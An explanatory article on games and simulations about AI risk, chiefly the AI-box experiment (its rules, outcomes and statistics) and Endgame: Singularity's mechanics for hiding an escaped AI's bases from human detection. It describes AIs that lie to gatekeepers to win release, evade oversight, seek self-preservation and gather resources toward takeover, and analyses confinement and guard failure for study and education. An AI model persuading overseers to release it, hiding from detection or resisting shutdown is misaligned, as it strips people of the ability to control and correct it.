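# Games and simulations that teach AI risk

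## What these games are and the ideas they use

Games and simulations about AI risk let people act out situations in which an AI escapes human control or its developers try to prevent that. Some are single-player computer games. Others are group exercises for officials and engineers, and the oldest one covered here is a typed conversation between two people. Hobbyists made many of them, and academic researchers made a few.

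Endgame: Singularity, a free strategy game from 2005, puts the player in a typical position within the first few minutes. The player is a program created accidentally by a programming error, and no human knows it is awake. It starts with two bases in North America and can spend its processing time on research or on paid jobs, which earn money for more computers. More bases let it grow faster and make it more likely to survive losing one, but they also give humans more to find. According to Ubuntu's *singularity* manual page, groups of humans who suspect the program's presence destroy its bases. The player therefore has to choose between growing now and staying small and unnoticed for longer.

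### The ideas

Compute is the computing power needed to train and run an AI system. In Endgame: Singularity, the AI uses compute to earn money and spends the money on more compute, so its growth speeds up. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that each machine earns enough to buy another in ten days. One machine becomes two after ten days, four after twenty and 1,024 after a hundred, with half of those arriving in the last ten days. A takeoff is a period like this, in which an AI's abilities or resources grow faster and faster. Research can speed up growth further. If the AI learns to get more work out of each machine, the doubling time falls to nine days and then to eight.

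Confinement, also called boxing, means keeping an AI on a system with few, guarded links to the outside world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, opened his 2002 description of the AI-box experiment with an imagined argument about confinement. One speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single communications channel to the programmers, who would let the AI out only once they were convinced it was safe. The other replies that the human is the weak point, because an AI much smarter than a person could talk someone into letting it out.

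Oversight covers all the ways people watch, restrict, correct or shut down an AI system, including confinement. Players of Endgame: Singularity practise evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans, which Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists among the abilities that could lead to a loss of control.

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend. It need not be hostile, or broken in any ordinary sense. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2003. Someone gives a very capable AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It makes far more than anyone wanted, using up whatever matter it can reach, including people.

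The argument that a paperclip-making AI would come into conflict with humanity relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have the same intermediate aims. An AI that has been switched off can't make paperclips, prove theorems or treat patients, and extra money, matter and compute would help with all three. A capable agent with almost any open-ended goal therefore has a reason to stay running and gather resources, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. How strongly any particular system would act on those reasons is a separate question.

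Games tend to require players to behave as the thesis predicts in order to win. The player of Endgame: Singularity cannot finish without surviving and expanding, so sensible players do both. Playing that role makes the thesis easy to grasp, but it does not test the thesis, because the designers decided beforehand that survival and expansion would be rewarded.

### From 2002 to 2026

The main games, in order of date:

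- **2002:** the AI-box experiment, in which one person plays a confined AI (the AI party) and tries to persuade another (the Gatekeeper) to release it.
- **2005:** Endgame: Singularity, in which the player is the AI and hides from the whole world.
- **2017:** Universal Paperclips, a browser game by Frank Lantz of New York University that puts the player in the place of Bostrom's paperclip maximizer.
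- **2018:** a mod, or add-on, for the commercial strategy game Civilization V, in which nations can build a superintelligence, an AI well beyond human ability.
- **2019:** Intelligence Rising, a role-play about governments and technology companies, which gained a fixed structure around this time after two years of free-form sessions.
- **2023:** The Treacherous Turn, a tabletop role-playing game in which the players jointly act as one misaligned AI.
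- **2025 and 2026:** a run of small browser games, most of them about managing an AI company.

Some of these links are documented. Universal Paperclips takes its premise from Bostrom, and in *Making and Meeting Moloch* the designer of Project Basilisk, one of the 2026 browser games, credits Universal Paperclips as the inspiration. In *rogue subroutine*, awarewolfgames offers a short strategy game about a hidden AI as a homage to Endgame: Singularity. Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) managed the Civilization mod and co-developed Intelligence Rising. Shared ideas are enough to explain the other similarities, without assuming that one designer copied another.

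The recent games come in two sorts. In some, including *The Choice Before Us* (2025), *Project Basilisk* (2026) and *AI Lab* (2026), the player runs an AI laboratory. The galaxy.click listing for *Project Basilisk* (2026) describes the job as hiring researchers, buying compute and racing to be first to AGI (artificial general intelligence), an AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. In others, the player is still a fugitive AI. In Ironspike Studios' *Rogue Signal*, published in November 2026, the player spreads from machine to machine across 32 regions of a world map while a hunter called the Sentinel closes in. Commercial publishers have also released games with an AI in the lead role, such as *Heart of the Machine*, a role-playing strategy game about a newly sentient AI, which Hafer (2026) reviewed in *Artificial Imperium*.

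A player who controls an escaped AI has to balance growth against the risk of being discovered. In games about running an AI lab, the player chooses between speed and safety, usually with a rival close behind, and can lose by being careful as well as by being reckless. Someone who has only played as the AI will have thought a lot about how oversight fails, but very little about why a company might skimp on it.

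### Who decides what happens

All of this material invents a situation and follows it forward. The formats part ways over who settles the next step.

In a thought experiment, the author works out what happens. Bostrom, for example, assumes an AI has a certain goal and level of ability, then reasons about what would result. Readers make no moves, and if they doubt a step, they can respond only with another argument.

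The AI-box experiment is a thought experiment that two people act out. Its premises are imaginary, but the players decide what is said. Yudkowsky wanted it acted out because of an imagined argument in which a sceptic cannot think of anything an AI might say to change a settled mind. More debate was unlikely to help, because the dispute was about whether an AI could find words that the sceptic had failed to imagine. Acting it out lets another person try to find those words. However, a human has to play the superhuman AI, a limitation that a purely imagined case does not have. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

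In a rule-based game, code determines the outcome of each action. The designer sets in advance what an action requires, what it yields and how likely it is to go wrong, including the odds of any chance events. Players can learn the rules, exploit them or quit, but they cannot argue with them. In the mod described in CSER's *Civilization V video game mod superintelligent AI* announcement, for example, a player who allows too little investment in AI safety research can lose immediately when a rogue superintelligence destroys humanity. That outcome reflects what the mod's makers believe about AI, and the game would produce it even if they were mistaken.

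In a refereed role-play, players announce what their president or chief executive does, and a referee, called a facilitator or game master in some games, decides what happens next. Players can try actions that no programmer foresaw, but much depends on the referee's judgement. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) acknowledge in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* that outcomes in their free-form sessions depended heavily on the facilitator's view of the world. They tried to correct for this by keeping up with AI research and by asking players, right after each game, to record any ruling they disagreed with. The free format also made the sessions vary so much that the team found it hard to identify patterns across them.

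These categories overlap. Intelligence Rising, the structured version of the same role-play, uses a fixed technology tree and dice rolls to decide whether research succeeds (Gruetzemacher and Avin, 2025). In The Treacherous Turn, a game master controls the humans who oppose the AI, while dice and written rules determine much of the rest (Kokotajlo, 2023, *The Treacherous Turn is finished!*). A result in such a game can come from a written rule, a dice roll or the judgment of the person running it, and it helps to know which.

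### Persuading, training and exploring

Designers give several reasons for making these games, and they often give more than one at once.

Many of these games are meant to persuade, or at least inform, the general public. Avin said of the Civilization mod that games can "deliver a complex message to a wide audience". Nick, in *A browser game about AI safety*, hopes people will send The Choice Before Us to friends and relatives who have heard of alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) but don't see why it matters. mmilovanovic87 (2026), in *AI Lab*, wanted players to feel the incentive to cut corners, which most written explanations leave abstract.

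Training is for a much smaller group. Avin and colleagues built their role-play partly for AI developers and policy professionals, who may one day face decisions like those in the game and could make their first mistakes there, where they do little harm.

The same authors also wanted to explore what might happen, which requires a game that can surprise the people who run it. They suggested that about one action in ten should be a long shot, which the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening in reality, because ordinary forecasting tends to miss unlikely events with large effects.

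Success means something different for persuasive games, exploratory games and training exercises. A persuasive game succeeds if players come away understanding its lesson, even if that lesson was fixed from the start. An exploratory game is worthless if its result is fixed. A training exercise can be useful even with a far-fetched scenario if participants later make better decisions, just as a fire drill is useful even when a fire is unlikely.

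Problems arise when someone designs a game for one purpose and interprets its results for another. In MIT Technology Review's *A game of Civilization may help people understand AI's existential threat*, Avin said the team behind the Civilization mod wanted to test its own understanding of the risk and see how players would respond. The mod was also an outreach tool. Players' choices might teach the team something about people, but the share of games that end in catastrophe would mostly reflect how dangerous the team had chosen to make the AI.

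The role-play's timescale raises a similar problem. Each turn covers one or two years, and dramatic advances arrive within a few turns. Avin and colleagues chose that pace partly for the drama and partly because decision-makers most need practice if change does come quickly. They tell players about this bias toward fast change in every debrief. The pace is reasonable for a training exercise, but anyone who took the resulting story as a forecast would be mistaking the designers' assumption for a finding. Treating an invented outcome as if somebody had observed it is an error called fictional evidence.

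Some designers mainly wanted to make a good game. Endgame: Singularity began as an entry in a contest to write a complete game within a week, though its home page, *Simulation of an AI*, calls it "a simulation of a true AI". Nick says The Choice Before Us is not a simulation and admits to making trade-offs for the sake of fun. By contrast, the designer of Project Basilisk wrote down a ranking of priorities that put meaning first, followed by education, balance and fun.

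### What evidence there is

These differences affect what people can learn from the material. For enacted arguments, the main evidence is the record of who played and who won. In the AI-box experiment, that record is often the only evidence, because Yudkowsky's rules keep the conversation secret unless both people agree to publish it.

Rule-based games can be far more open. Endgame: Singularity is free software, so anyone can inspect its code and data. In *Thanks for the game!*, a mailing-list thread started by the player mordant23 (2012), Charlie Nolan, who wrote the hardest difficulty level, pointed to the file that holds the exact running costs of each base. Critics can look up the game's assumptions in these files instead of guessing at them from play, though the files don't show whether those assumptions are right.

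Refereed exercises leave notes, debriefs and the memories of the people who ran them. Avin and colleagues drew on more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants each. These records can show what people do when they play a president or a laboratory head in front of a particular referee, but it is harder to tell how closely the real office-holders would match the players.

We can judge whether the AIs in the games resemble real ones by observing how real AI systems behave under restrictions and what resources they need to run. Finding out whether players learn anything requires studying the players, and designers' usage figures are a poor substitute. For example, nearly two-thirds of the people who started the first release of Project Basilisk left within five minutes. That gives some indication of the game's appeal to strangers, but only testing the remaining players would show what they learned.

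## The rules, results and limits of the AI-box experiment

Yudkowsky devised the AI-box experiment to settle one dispute, and its rules are hard to understand without knowing about it. People he argued with online kept proposing to build an AI and confine it until it had convinced them that it was friendly. When he replied that a superhuman AI would talk its way out, they said they couldn't imagine any words that would change their minds. In a mailing-list message of 7 July 2002, he told a sceptic that the experiment was meant to show that these people were wrong.

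One release is enough to refute a particular person's claim that nothing could persuade them. Estimating how often guards would give in takes many more games, and no number of games would test the hardware or the software. Yudkowsky mostly agreed with another correspondent who suggested that an AI able to outargue its jailer would never be in the box in the first place. He still expected people to propose bigger boxes, such as a sealed laboratory, and thought a clear demonstration that humans can't keep the AI in would make all those proposals moot. But the experiment can't rule out every such proposal, because if one person with a release button proves unreliable, an organisation can take the button away or require a second person to press another.

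### The 2002 protocol

Yudkowsky had already played two games when he announced a suggested protocol on 6 July 2002. The only agreed rules in those games were secrecy and a two-hour minimum, but he says he kept to the AI party's rules in both. He thought of the Gatekeeper's rules only afterwards, and wished he had done so sooner.

Before playing, the players agree on the game's length and on a handicap, a sum the AI party will pay the Gatekeeper for keeping the AI confined. The handicap gives the Gatekeeper a small real reason not to release the AI. The players then announce the game and the handicap in a public forum before they start, which makes it harder to hide a game that went badly.

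They then talk by text in a private channel. Yudkowsky recommends at least two hours, because typing is slow. The Gatekeeper has to take part throughout, and may not turn away from the screen and listen to music. Until the minimum time is up, the Gatekeeper also may not arrange to destroy the AI's hardware the moment it argues for its freedom, because a Gatekeeper who never hears the AI's case has not shown that the case would fail. The minimum applies only to the Gatekeeper, and the AI party can continue for as long as the Gatekeeper is willing to listen. Yudkowsky told Hal Finney, a cryptographer on the same mailing list, that the second game lasted about four hours.

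The AI party may not offer or threaten anything outside the game, because otherwise a win might show only that people take bribes. The fictional AI can promise great wealth, but the person playing it can't promise the Gatekeeper a hundred dollars or hire somebody to intimidate them.

The AI party wins only if the Gatekeeper releases the AI voluntarily. Tricking the Gatekeeper into typing the words of release doesn't count, nor does persuading the Gatekeeper to accept a gift or grant limited access that a real AI could obviously use to escape. Yudkowsky excluded these tactics because the dispute was about changing a person's mind. Excluding them also makes the AI party's task harder than a real AI's would be.

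Only one person, the Gatekeeper, guards the AI, with both the power and the right to release it. The Gatekeeper can't consult real friends during the game or send the AI before an imaginary committee. Yudkowsky accepted that a real AI might find a night janitor easier to persuade, but the sceptics had made a claim about themselves, and using a single Gatekeeper tests that claim directly.

One unusual rule lets the AI party decide the results of any test the Gatekeeper runs on the AI. If the Gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI party can say it has provided one, and the Gatekeeper can't then say that it killed the patients. The AI party also decides what an inspection of the AI's source code shows, since Yudkowsky assumes an AI advanced enough to rewrite its code and disguise its thoughts. If the Gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI party can say that the week has passed. The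 rule stops the Gatekeeper from dodging the argument by demanding things that no human player can produce. It covers only what is true in the fiction, so the Gatekeeper can accept every stated fact and still refuse to let the AI out.

The Gatekeeper does not have to justify a refusal, and may resist with good logic or bad or even drop out of character. The AI party may lie, so the Gatekeeper cannot tell whether the AI in the story is honest. Yudkowsky did not try to make the contest balanced, because finding that one side has no chance would still answer the experiment's question. Role-players want both sides to have a fair chance, so he asked people who ran an AI box as ordinary role-play to label it as such. A correspondent later quoted this request and objected that good role-play needs no winners.

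The loser reports the result. A Gatekeeper who released the AI sends a message saying so, and otherwise the AI party announces that it failed. The Gatekeeper settles any dispute about the rules. One sceptic asked what would happen if the AI party lied about following them. Yudkowsky answered that the AI party can't cheat without the Gatekeeper's consent, and that getting that consent would itself show something.

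The secrecy rule covers everything except the outcome. It spares the players embarrassment, but its main purpose is to keep people from judging the conversations in hindsight. On 9 July 2002, Yudkowsky turned down a request for the conversations because he expected readers to look through them and decide that they would not have been convinced.

### The games and their outcomes

Yudkowsky played the AI party five times and won three.

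| When | Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Did the Gatekeeper release the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Nathan Russell | $10 | Yes |
| July 2002 | David McFadzean | $20 | Yes |
| By 2008 | Carl Shulman | Thousands of dollars | Yes |
| By 2008 | Russell Wallace | Thousands of dollars | No |
| By 2008 | D. Alex | Thousands of dollars | No |

A Gatekeeper who gave in during 2002 missed out on $10 or $20, but in the later games Gatekeepers offered to pay Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He thought they were curious rather than sincerely convinced that even a superhuman AI would fail to persuade them, but the money tempted him to play anyway. He stopped after two losses in a row because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose.

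The fullest later record is that of Tuxedage, a pseudonymous member of the online forum LessWrong, who lost a first game as the AI party in January 2013. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two wins that September, one as Gatekeeper against Fjoelsvider and one as the AI party against SoundLogic. Tuxedage lost two more games and won two more by the end of the year, and gave the final tally as three wins and three losses. That tally adds up if it leaves out the game as Gatekeeper.

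Tuxedage also banned Gatekeepers from typing a single letter after every message without thinking about it and from browsing other websites while the AI party talks, both of which Yudkowsky's rules allow. Tuxedage argued that both break the players' immersion and go against the spirit of the experiment. A Gatekeeper who has to consider what the AI party writes is presumably easier to persuade, so results under the two sets of rules are not directly comparable.

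SoundLogic had been unable to imagine what kind of argument might work, and was curious about the game. Asked afterwards whether the decision still seemed right, SoundLogic said no, and described going through something like a phase of wanting to let the AI out. A real guard's second thoughts would come too late, because a brief lapse in judgment is enough to release the AI.

*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* reports another Gatekeeper's defeat. In its summary of the rules, a Gatekeeper who lasts two full hours without typing the words that release the AI wins automatically. Yudkowsky's own rules let the conversation continue if the Gatekeeper is willing, which is how McFadzean lost in overtime.

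In many other accounts, the Gatekeeper refused to let the AI out. One Gatekeeper did so in a game played for points on the forum. An AI party who had prepared a script also lost. Another played informal games against several Gatekeepers and found them all too cautious to let out even a disabled fragment of the AI. In 2013 Tuxedage knew of only one other winning AI party besides Yudkowsky, out of a great many games, and considered a Gatekeeper's loss a statistical anomaly.

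In the largest series, which is also the hardest to use, Justin Corwin played a similar game 26 times, with no time limit and with people Corwin had approached. According to second-hand accounts, Corwin got out often but not always, which is too vague to give a win rate.

### What so few games can show

Yudkowsky's three wins in five games give a raw release rate of 60%, but five games leave the underlying rate very uncertain. A standard way to estimate it is to treat every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely at first, then give more weight to the rates that predict the results better. After *w* releases in *n* games, the weighted average is (*w* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For Yudkowsky's games that is 4/7, or 57%, and the central 95% of the weight lies between about 22% and 88%. The record is therefore consistent with Gatekeepers giving in anywhere from about one time in five to nearly nine times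 in ten.

Adding the six games Tuxedage played as the AI party brings the total to six releases in eleven games. The average becomes 54%, and the range narrows to 28–79%. It is unclear what this rate would measure, because the games mix two AI players of different skill and Gatekeepers with different motives.

The results are stronger evidence against the idea that releases almost never happen. If each of Yudkowsky's Gatekeepers had a 1% chance of giving in, three or more releases would occur in about one of every 100,000 sets of five games, and with a 5% chance, in about one of every 860. If the reports are honest, it is hard to maintain that a human playing the AI has almost no hope against this kind of Gatekeeper.

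Gatekeepers in general may give in less than half the time, because players have more reason to write about a surprising win than an uneventful loss. If, to invent a number, another 40 unreported games all ended in refusal, the rate would be six releases in 51 games, or about 12%.

A rate well below that could still be unacceptable for a real guard, who has to refuse every time. If each conversation carries a 5% risk of release, the chance of getting through 50 independent conversations without one is 0.95^50, or about 8%, which leaves a 92% chance of at least one release. The chance of a release passes 50% by the fourteenth conversation. Even at a 1% risk per conversation, it reaches 39% after 50 conversations.

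The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the conversations are independent. Suppose that 5% of people would always give in and the other 95% never would. With 50 different guards, the chance of a release would still be 92%. With a single guard who had all 50 conversations, it would be only 5%, because a person who held firm once would hold firm every time. Under that assumption, an organisation should choose its guards carefully and keep the ones who have held firm. Long service offers much less protection if a guard's resolve varies from day to day or if the AI learns from each failure.

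By the same arithmetic, adding a second guard lowers the risk. If release needs two people's consent and each has an independent 5% chance of giving in, the risk per attempt drops to 0.25%, and 50 attempts give about a 12% chance of a release. Yudkowsky listed several variants with more than one guard for other people to try. In one, the AI party has to persuade all or a majority of a committee. In another, each Gatekeeper can release the AI alone but is only allowed to do so with the others' agreement, and the AI can talk to each of them in secret. This would test whether the AI can turn the guards against one another, in which case their decisions would no longer be independent, as the 12% figure assumes. He also suggested counting it as a win if the AI tricks a Gatekeeper into accepting a harmful gift, with a third person reading the conversation to judge.

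### Objections to the experiment

Secrecy weakens the results more than anything else. Outsiders can't check whether the players kept to the rules or how hard the Gatekeeper resisted, and this matters more when a result is surprising. If a reader began by giving each Gatekeeper a 1% chance of losing, the wins would be a 1-in-100,000 coincidence. Even a one-in-a-thousand suspicion that the players staged them would then make staging a more likely explanation than coincidence. Yudkowsky wants the reader to conclude instead that the 1% was too low, but he has withheld the record that would best support this.

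There is some evidence that the games weren't staged. The Gatekeepers announced their own defeats, and Yudkowsky reported his own losses. Russell Wallace, who beat him, said that Yudkowsky used no unfair tricks and followed both the letter and the spirit of the rules. The worry about hindsight is also reasonable because, as a commenter on Tuxedage's report pointed out, a reader who sees through one approach may forget that the AI party would have chosen a different one for a different Gatekeeper. A trusted reader can solve part of the problem. Someone other than the players read the record of the SoundLogic game and confirmed that it followed the rules. That is stronger evidence than the players' word alone, although outsiders still can't judge whether SoundLogic gave in too easily.

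Secrecy creates another problem, which better verification would not solve. If people outside the game don't know why a guard failed, they can't train the next guard to do better. If the purpose had been to improve confinement, it would have been worth publishing at least some of the games that guards lost, even though readers would have judged the guards with hindsight.

Critics also point out that the players choose themselves. This was deliberate in the original dispute, when Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who advocated confinement and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. A random member of the public who gave in would have proved nothing about those advocates. The later games moved away from this policy. Shulman, the only Gatekeeper to lose at high stakes, said he had tried to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see how Yudkowsky would do it. Such curious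 people may be unusually willing to engage with a strange argument, and a laboratory would presumably look for different qualities in a guard. The AI players are also self-selected, since few people volunteer for the role unless they think they are persuasive.

The power to dictate facts seems to favour the AI party. Engineers with a real AI could ask independent experts to review its proposals or look for signs of deception inside it, and some of those checks might work. In the game, such checks can't help because the AI party dictates their results. Yudkowsky's defence is that the Gatekeeper can always reply that the facts make no difference. This is a good answer to someone who claimed to be able to refuse no matter what, but a weaker one to the people who proposed keeping the AI boxed until it proved itself friendly, because their plan relied on telling real proof from fake. The rules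 make that impossible from the outset, so the game doesn't test the most useful part of their plan.

Finney wondered how committed the first two Gatekeepers had been, and what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds. He proposed that other people question the Gatekeeper in public before the game and supply reasons for keeping the AI confined, so that everyone could see how firm the Gatekeeper's commitment was. Yudkowsky liked the idea and said he would suggest it for the next game.

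Shulman later argued that the AI party can't beat anyone with a serious motive outside the game, whether money or reputation. The record fits that view, since Yudkowsky beat the two Gatekeepers who had little to lose and Shulman, who had more at stake but tried not to care, and then lost to the other two. But five games are too few to establish it. If the stakes made no difference, both losses would still fall among the three high-stakes games 30% of the time. If Shulman is counted with the low-stakes players because of what he said afterwards, both losses would fall in the two remaining high-stakes games 10% of the time by chance.

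Higher stakes would not always favour the guard, either. A real Gatekeeper would have far more to fear from a release than losing a few thousand dollars, but also far more to gain, because a trustworthy AI could do enormous good outside the box. Shulman made this point too. A Gatekeeper in the game gives up nothing by refusing a fictional cancer cure, whereas a guard who believed in a real cure would be denying it to actual patients. The game removes most of the pressure both to release the AI and to keep it boxed, and nobody knows which it reduces more.

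The simplest objection is that a Gatekeeper can win by typing "no" for two hours. The rules allow this, which is why the releases surprised people. But if a real AI's guard were always going to refuse, the builders could leave out any way to release it. They include one because they hope to use it once they are convinced the AI is safe. Their guard therefore has to remain open to good arguments while rejecting bad ones, which is much harder than always saying no.

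The builders could also give the power to release the AI only to people who never talk to it. If the AI won over someone it talked to, that person could argue for its release but couldn't release it. The experiment gave a single Gatekeeper full authority in order to test the sceptics' claim about their own willpower, and laboratories don't have to copy that arrangement. Although he lost, Shulman continued to support confinement as a precaution that takes little effort, particularly for systems only modestly more capable than people.

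A final limit is that nobody knows how well a human stands in for a superhuman mind, though the experiment probably understates the risk. If a human can sometimes get out using only words, a much more persuasive AI should manage it at least as often under the same rules. Most AI parties seem to fail, but no number of gatekeeper wins against amateurs would show that the box could hold such an AI.

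### Persuasion by AI systems

Yudkowsky called his results anecdotal and left readers to decide whether such evidence is better than none. In 2002 a human had to play the AI because no machine could hold a persuasive conversation, but machines now can. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has listed skill at persuasion among the risks that people once considered theoretical but now see in deployed systems.

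If AI systems can match the most persuasive people, it no longer matters much whether Yudkowsky's wins depended on a rare talent.

The danger also depends on whether persuasion builds up. If small nudges accumulated over weeks, the risk of a guard giving in would rise with each conversation, and a calculation that holds it at 5% would understate the danger. If the nudges faded, most of the danger would come from a few intense conversations, roughly like those in the AI-box experiment.

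Measuring how far a chatbot can shift opinions, or how much it can raise for charity, would not show how a forewarned Gatekeeper would behave. The Gatekeeper knows before the conversation starts that the other side wants to be let out and will lie to achieve it, and has resolved to refuse. People deciding whether to donate have no duty to refuse, and many may be glad afterwards that they gave. Opinion on an economic policy can also shift by degrees, whereas a Gatekeeper either releases the AI or doesn't. An average shift in opinion could come from many people moving a little or some people moving a lot, and either way it would not give the probability that a determined person abandons a firm commitment.

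A closer test would put a current AI model in the role of the AI party and pay Gatekeepers a substantial bonus for refusing. The researchers would register every game in advance and have an independent reader check the conversations. To be 95% confident that the risk of release is below 5% per conversation, they would need 59 games in a row without a release. This result would apply only to the model they tested and to guards like the ones they recruited.

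## How Endgame: Singularity models an escaped AI

Endgame: Singularity begins at about the point where the AI-box experiment ends, after the Gatekeeper has released the AI. Nobody is guarding the program because nobody knows it exists. Instead of persuading anyone, the player decides how much computing power to gather and where to keep it, while four groups of humans may discover any of it.

### Who made it, and why

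A programmer known as Evil Mr Henry, or EMH Software, wrote the game in August 2005 for the first PyWeek, a contest for games written in the programming language Python. The project's version history, *Changelog.txt*, dates the first release to 3 September. Players could not lose until 12 September, when humans became able to discover bases. Two days later, another release reduced the danger by giving every base a 14-day grace period and making suspicion fade with time.

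Because the code is open, other people could work on it. Debian's *Package* page credits Phil Bordelon, Adam Bark, Brian Reid and Charlie Nolan alongside Evil Mr Henry. Version 1.0 came out in July 2020, nine years after the last of the 0.30 releases, and version 1.1 followed in June 2025. The rules changed a good deal over those two decades, so a number from one version may be wrong for another.

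The developers' release notes cover balance, bugs and translations, and don't mention AI risk. But the developers did intend the game's accelerating research, which matters to the AI-risk reading. In a January 2007 gaming forum thread, started by a player asking for help (JWFokker, 2007), another player praised the way research speeds up towards the end. The developer replied that this was the theme the game had been working towards. It was mostly reviewers and players who connected the acceleration with arguments about real AI. *R09*, a class reading at UC Santa Cruz, instead uses the game to teach students how to author a game, and recommends its balance of systems and story.

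### From a stolen computer to a base outside the universe

The AI starts with almost no computing power. According to the manual, the AI's first bases are in North America, but the game has picked the starting continent at random since version 0.28 (May 2008).

The player divides the AI's processing power, which the game calls CPU, between jobs and research. Jobs pay a set amount per unit of CPU per day. Research leads to better-paid jobs, faster processors, new kinds of base and ways to avoid detection. Since version 0.28, a new base has needed CPU for design, money for parts and time for assembly. Finished bases also need upkeep, and in version 0.30b (July 2010), a base whose upkeep the player can't pay has a 1.5% chance per day of breaking down permanently.

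Debian's *bases_en_US.dat*, the file of base descriptions from version 0.30b, shows how the AI's bases improve. The simplest is one slow computer that the AI has taken over without its owner's knowledge. Renting server time gives 10 units of CPU, and a data centre gives 35 but requires a fake ID. With a better fake ID, the AI can rent a large warehouse and fill it with its own machines. A laboratory on the sea floor gets a research bonus. A time capsule, which is a small computer with a satellite link, adds hardly any CPU but is very hard to find.

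The player can't win without leaving Earth, because some research is too dangerous to do there. Every technology has a danger rating and every location has a safety rating. A base can contribute to a project only if its location is safe enough. This rule pushes the player to dig caverns on the Moon, then to build an outpost as far from Earth as practical. The last step is a "reality bubble" outside the universe, where the AI can run experiments that might destroy reality.

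The player wins by completing the final project, apotheosis, which in version 0.30b also removes upkeep and makes the AI impossible to find. Before then, the player loses if they run out of working processors or if any group's suspicion passes 100%. In the second case, according to Libregamewiki's *Endgame* page, all of humanity hunts the AI down.

None of this depends on the AI wanting anything beyond survival. The description in openports.pl's *The games/singularity port*, which packages version 1.1, includes the warning to the player that "all who find you will destroy you". Survival is therefore the AI's goal from the start, whereas Bostrom's paperclip maximizer would protect itself only to keep making paperclips. The AI does steal, forge documents and, as the developer told the forum, do a good deal of research into global mind control. But harming people is not its goal, and the game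 penalises it for getting caught rather than for the harm itself.

### How humans find a base

In 2007, a player named JWFokker complained that nothing seemed to stop the government from detecting the AI. Another player had researched four technologies that were supposed to reduce detection and noticed no difference. The developer's explanation applies to version 0.25, the current release at the time.

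Four groups can find the AI: the news media, scientists, covert agencies and the general public. At midnight each day, the game randomly determines whether each group finds each base, using the detection chance shown on the base's screen. The AI loses any base that a group finds.

The player can lower the chance of detection by choosing a better type of base, doing research, installing reactors and security equipment, or keeping suspicion low. Suspicion is a score for how alert a group is, and an alert group finds bases more easily. The developer advised players who wanted reactors and security to work on autonomous vehicles first, because having human workers on the site would defeat the purpose of hiding the base.

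Each new base gets a grace period equal to its construction time, so a base that took 14 days to build can run for another 14 before anybody can find it. According to another answer in the thread, humans can't find anything until after day 23, when they notice the first traces of the AI.

Later source code makes it possible to write out the whole calculation. For version 0.30b, Evil Mr Henry, Bordelon and colleagues (2008), in *base.py*, compute a base's daily chance of discovery by one group as

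*p* = *b* × (1 + *s*) × *t* × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *q*) × *L*

Here *b* is the starting chance for that type of base and *s* is the group's suspicion, from 0 to 1. Research lowers *t*, which starts at 1. The reactor and the security system reduce the chance by the fractions *r* and *q*, and *L* depends on the location. Putting a base to sleep, so that it does no work, halves the chance. An earlier *base.py* from version 0.28a, by Evil Mr Henry, Bordelon and colleagues (2008), uses the same factors.

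Suppose a base starts with a 5.5% chance of discovery per day across all four groups. If each group's suspicion is 40%, the chance rises to 7.7%. If research then cuts that by a quarter and a security system cuts the remainder by a fifth (both figures are invented), it falls to about 4.6%. Putting the base to sleep would halve it, to 2.3%.

This may explain why the player with four technologies saw no benefit. Research reduces the chance that humans find any given base, but a player who is doing well keeps adding bases. If research cuts that chance by a quarter and the player then builds a third more bases, humans find as many as before.

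The location factor depends on past discoveries. In the mailing-list thread that mordant23 started, Nolan explained that two discoveries in a row at the same location multiply the detection chance there by 1.32. A player who rebuilds immediately in the same place therefore takes a bigger risk than one who moves elsewhere.

Some details had changed by 2010. In Debian's *player.py*, a file from version 0.30b, the game no longer rolls for discovery at midnight but spreads the same daily chance over the hours. The grace period for a new base starts when construction does and, by default, lasts for twice the planned building time. That matches the developer's description as long as construction goes to plan, but if the player runs out of money and building stalls, the protection can expire before the base is finished. In 2007, the developer had given a similar explanation to a player called Morkath,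 whose warehouses kept disappearing before they were complete, saying that something was running short.

Morkath had also worked out how to exploit the first 23 days. A player would buy ten extra blocks of server time at once, use them to earn money and do research while nobody could find them, and then destroy nine around day 22, leaving two of the eleven. Another player built about twenty. Version 0.28 made this harder by ending the early protection for anyone who built too many bases. In version 0.30b, the limit on Normal difficulty is ten finished bases, so Morkath's eleven would exceed it.

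Version 0.28 also hid the detection chance, which players in 2007 could read off the screen. From May 2008, except on low difficulty, they had to research human society before the game would show how likely a base was to be found or how suspicious each group had become. In version 0.30b, the first such technology shows the chance to the nearest percent, and a second shows the exact figure. A new player therefore has to decide how fast to grow without knowing how much danger each new base adds.

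### Two sizes of warehouse

The developer illustrated the rules in 2007 with two warehouses. A small one holds 25 processors and has a total detection chance of 3.5% per day. A large one holds 65 processors and has a 5.5% chance, which is 2.6 times the processors for less than 1.6 times the risk.

Neither size of warehouse is safe for long. Once its grace period is over, a small warehouse has about a 34% chance (0.965^30) of lasting another 30 days, and a large one has about an 18% chance (0.945^30). A small warehouse is therefore more likely to last, but it takes three of them to match a large one.

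| | Three small warehouses | One large warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 75 | 65 |
| Chance per day that humans find at least one | 10.1% | 5.5% |
| Average discoveries in 30 days, if the player always replaces losses | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Chance that at least one survives 30 days without replacement | 72% | 18% |

(The third row leaves out the grace period that each replacement would get, and all the figures hold suspicion constant.)

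In the table, an AI with three small warehouses is much less likely to lose everything at once. Its hardware also lasts longer, since each processor has a 3.5% daily chance of being lost in a small warehouse and 5.5% in a large one. But the small warehouses lead to nearly twice as many discoveries, and each discovery makes a group more suspicious. In version 0.30b, suspicion rises by the same amount whether the humans find one stolen computer or a warehouse full of machines.

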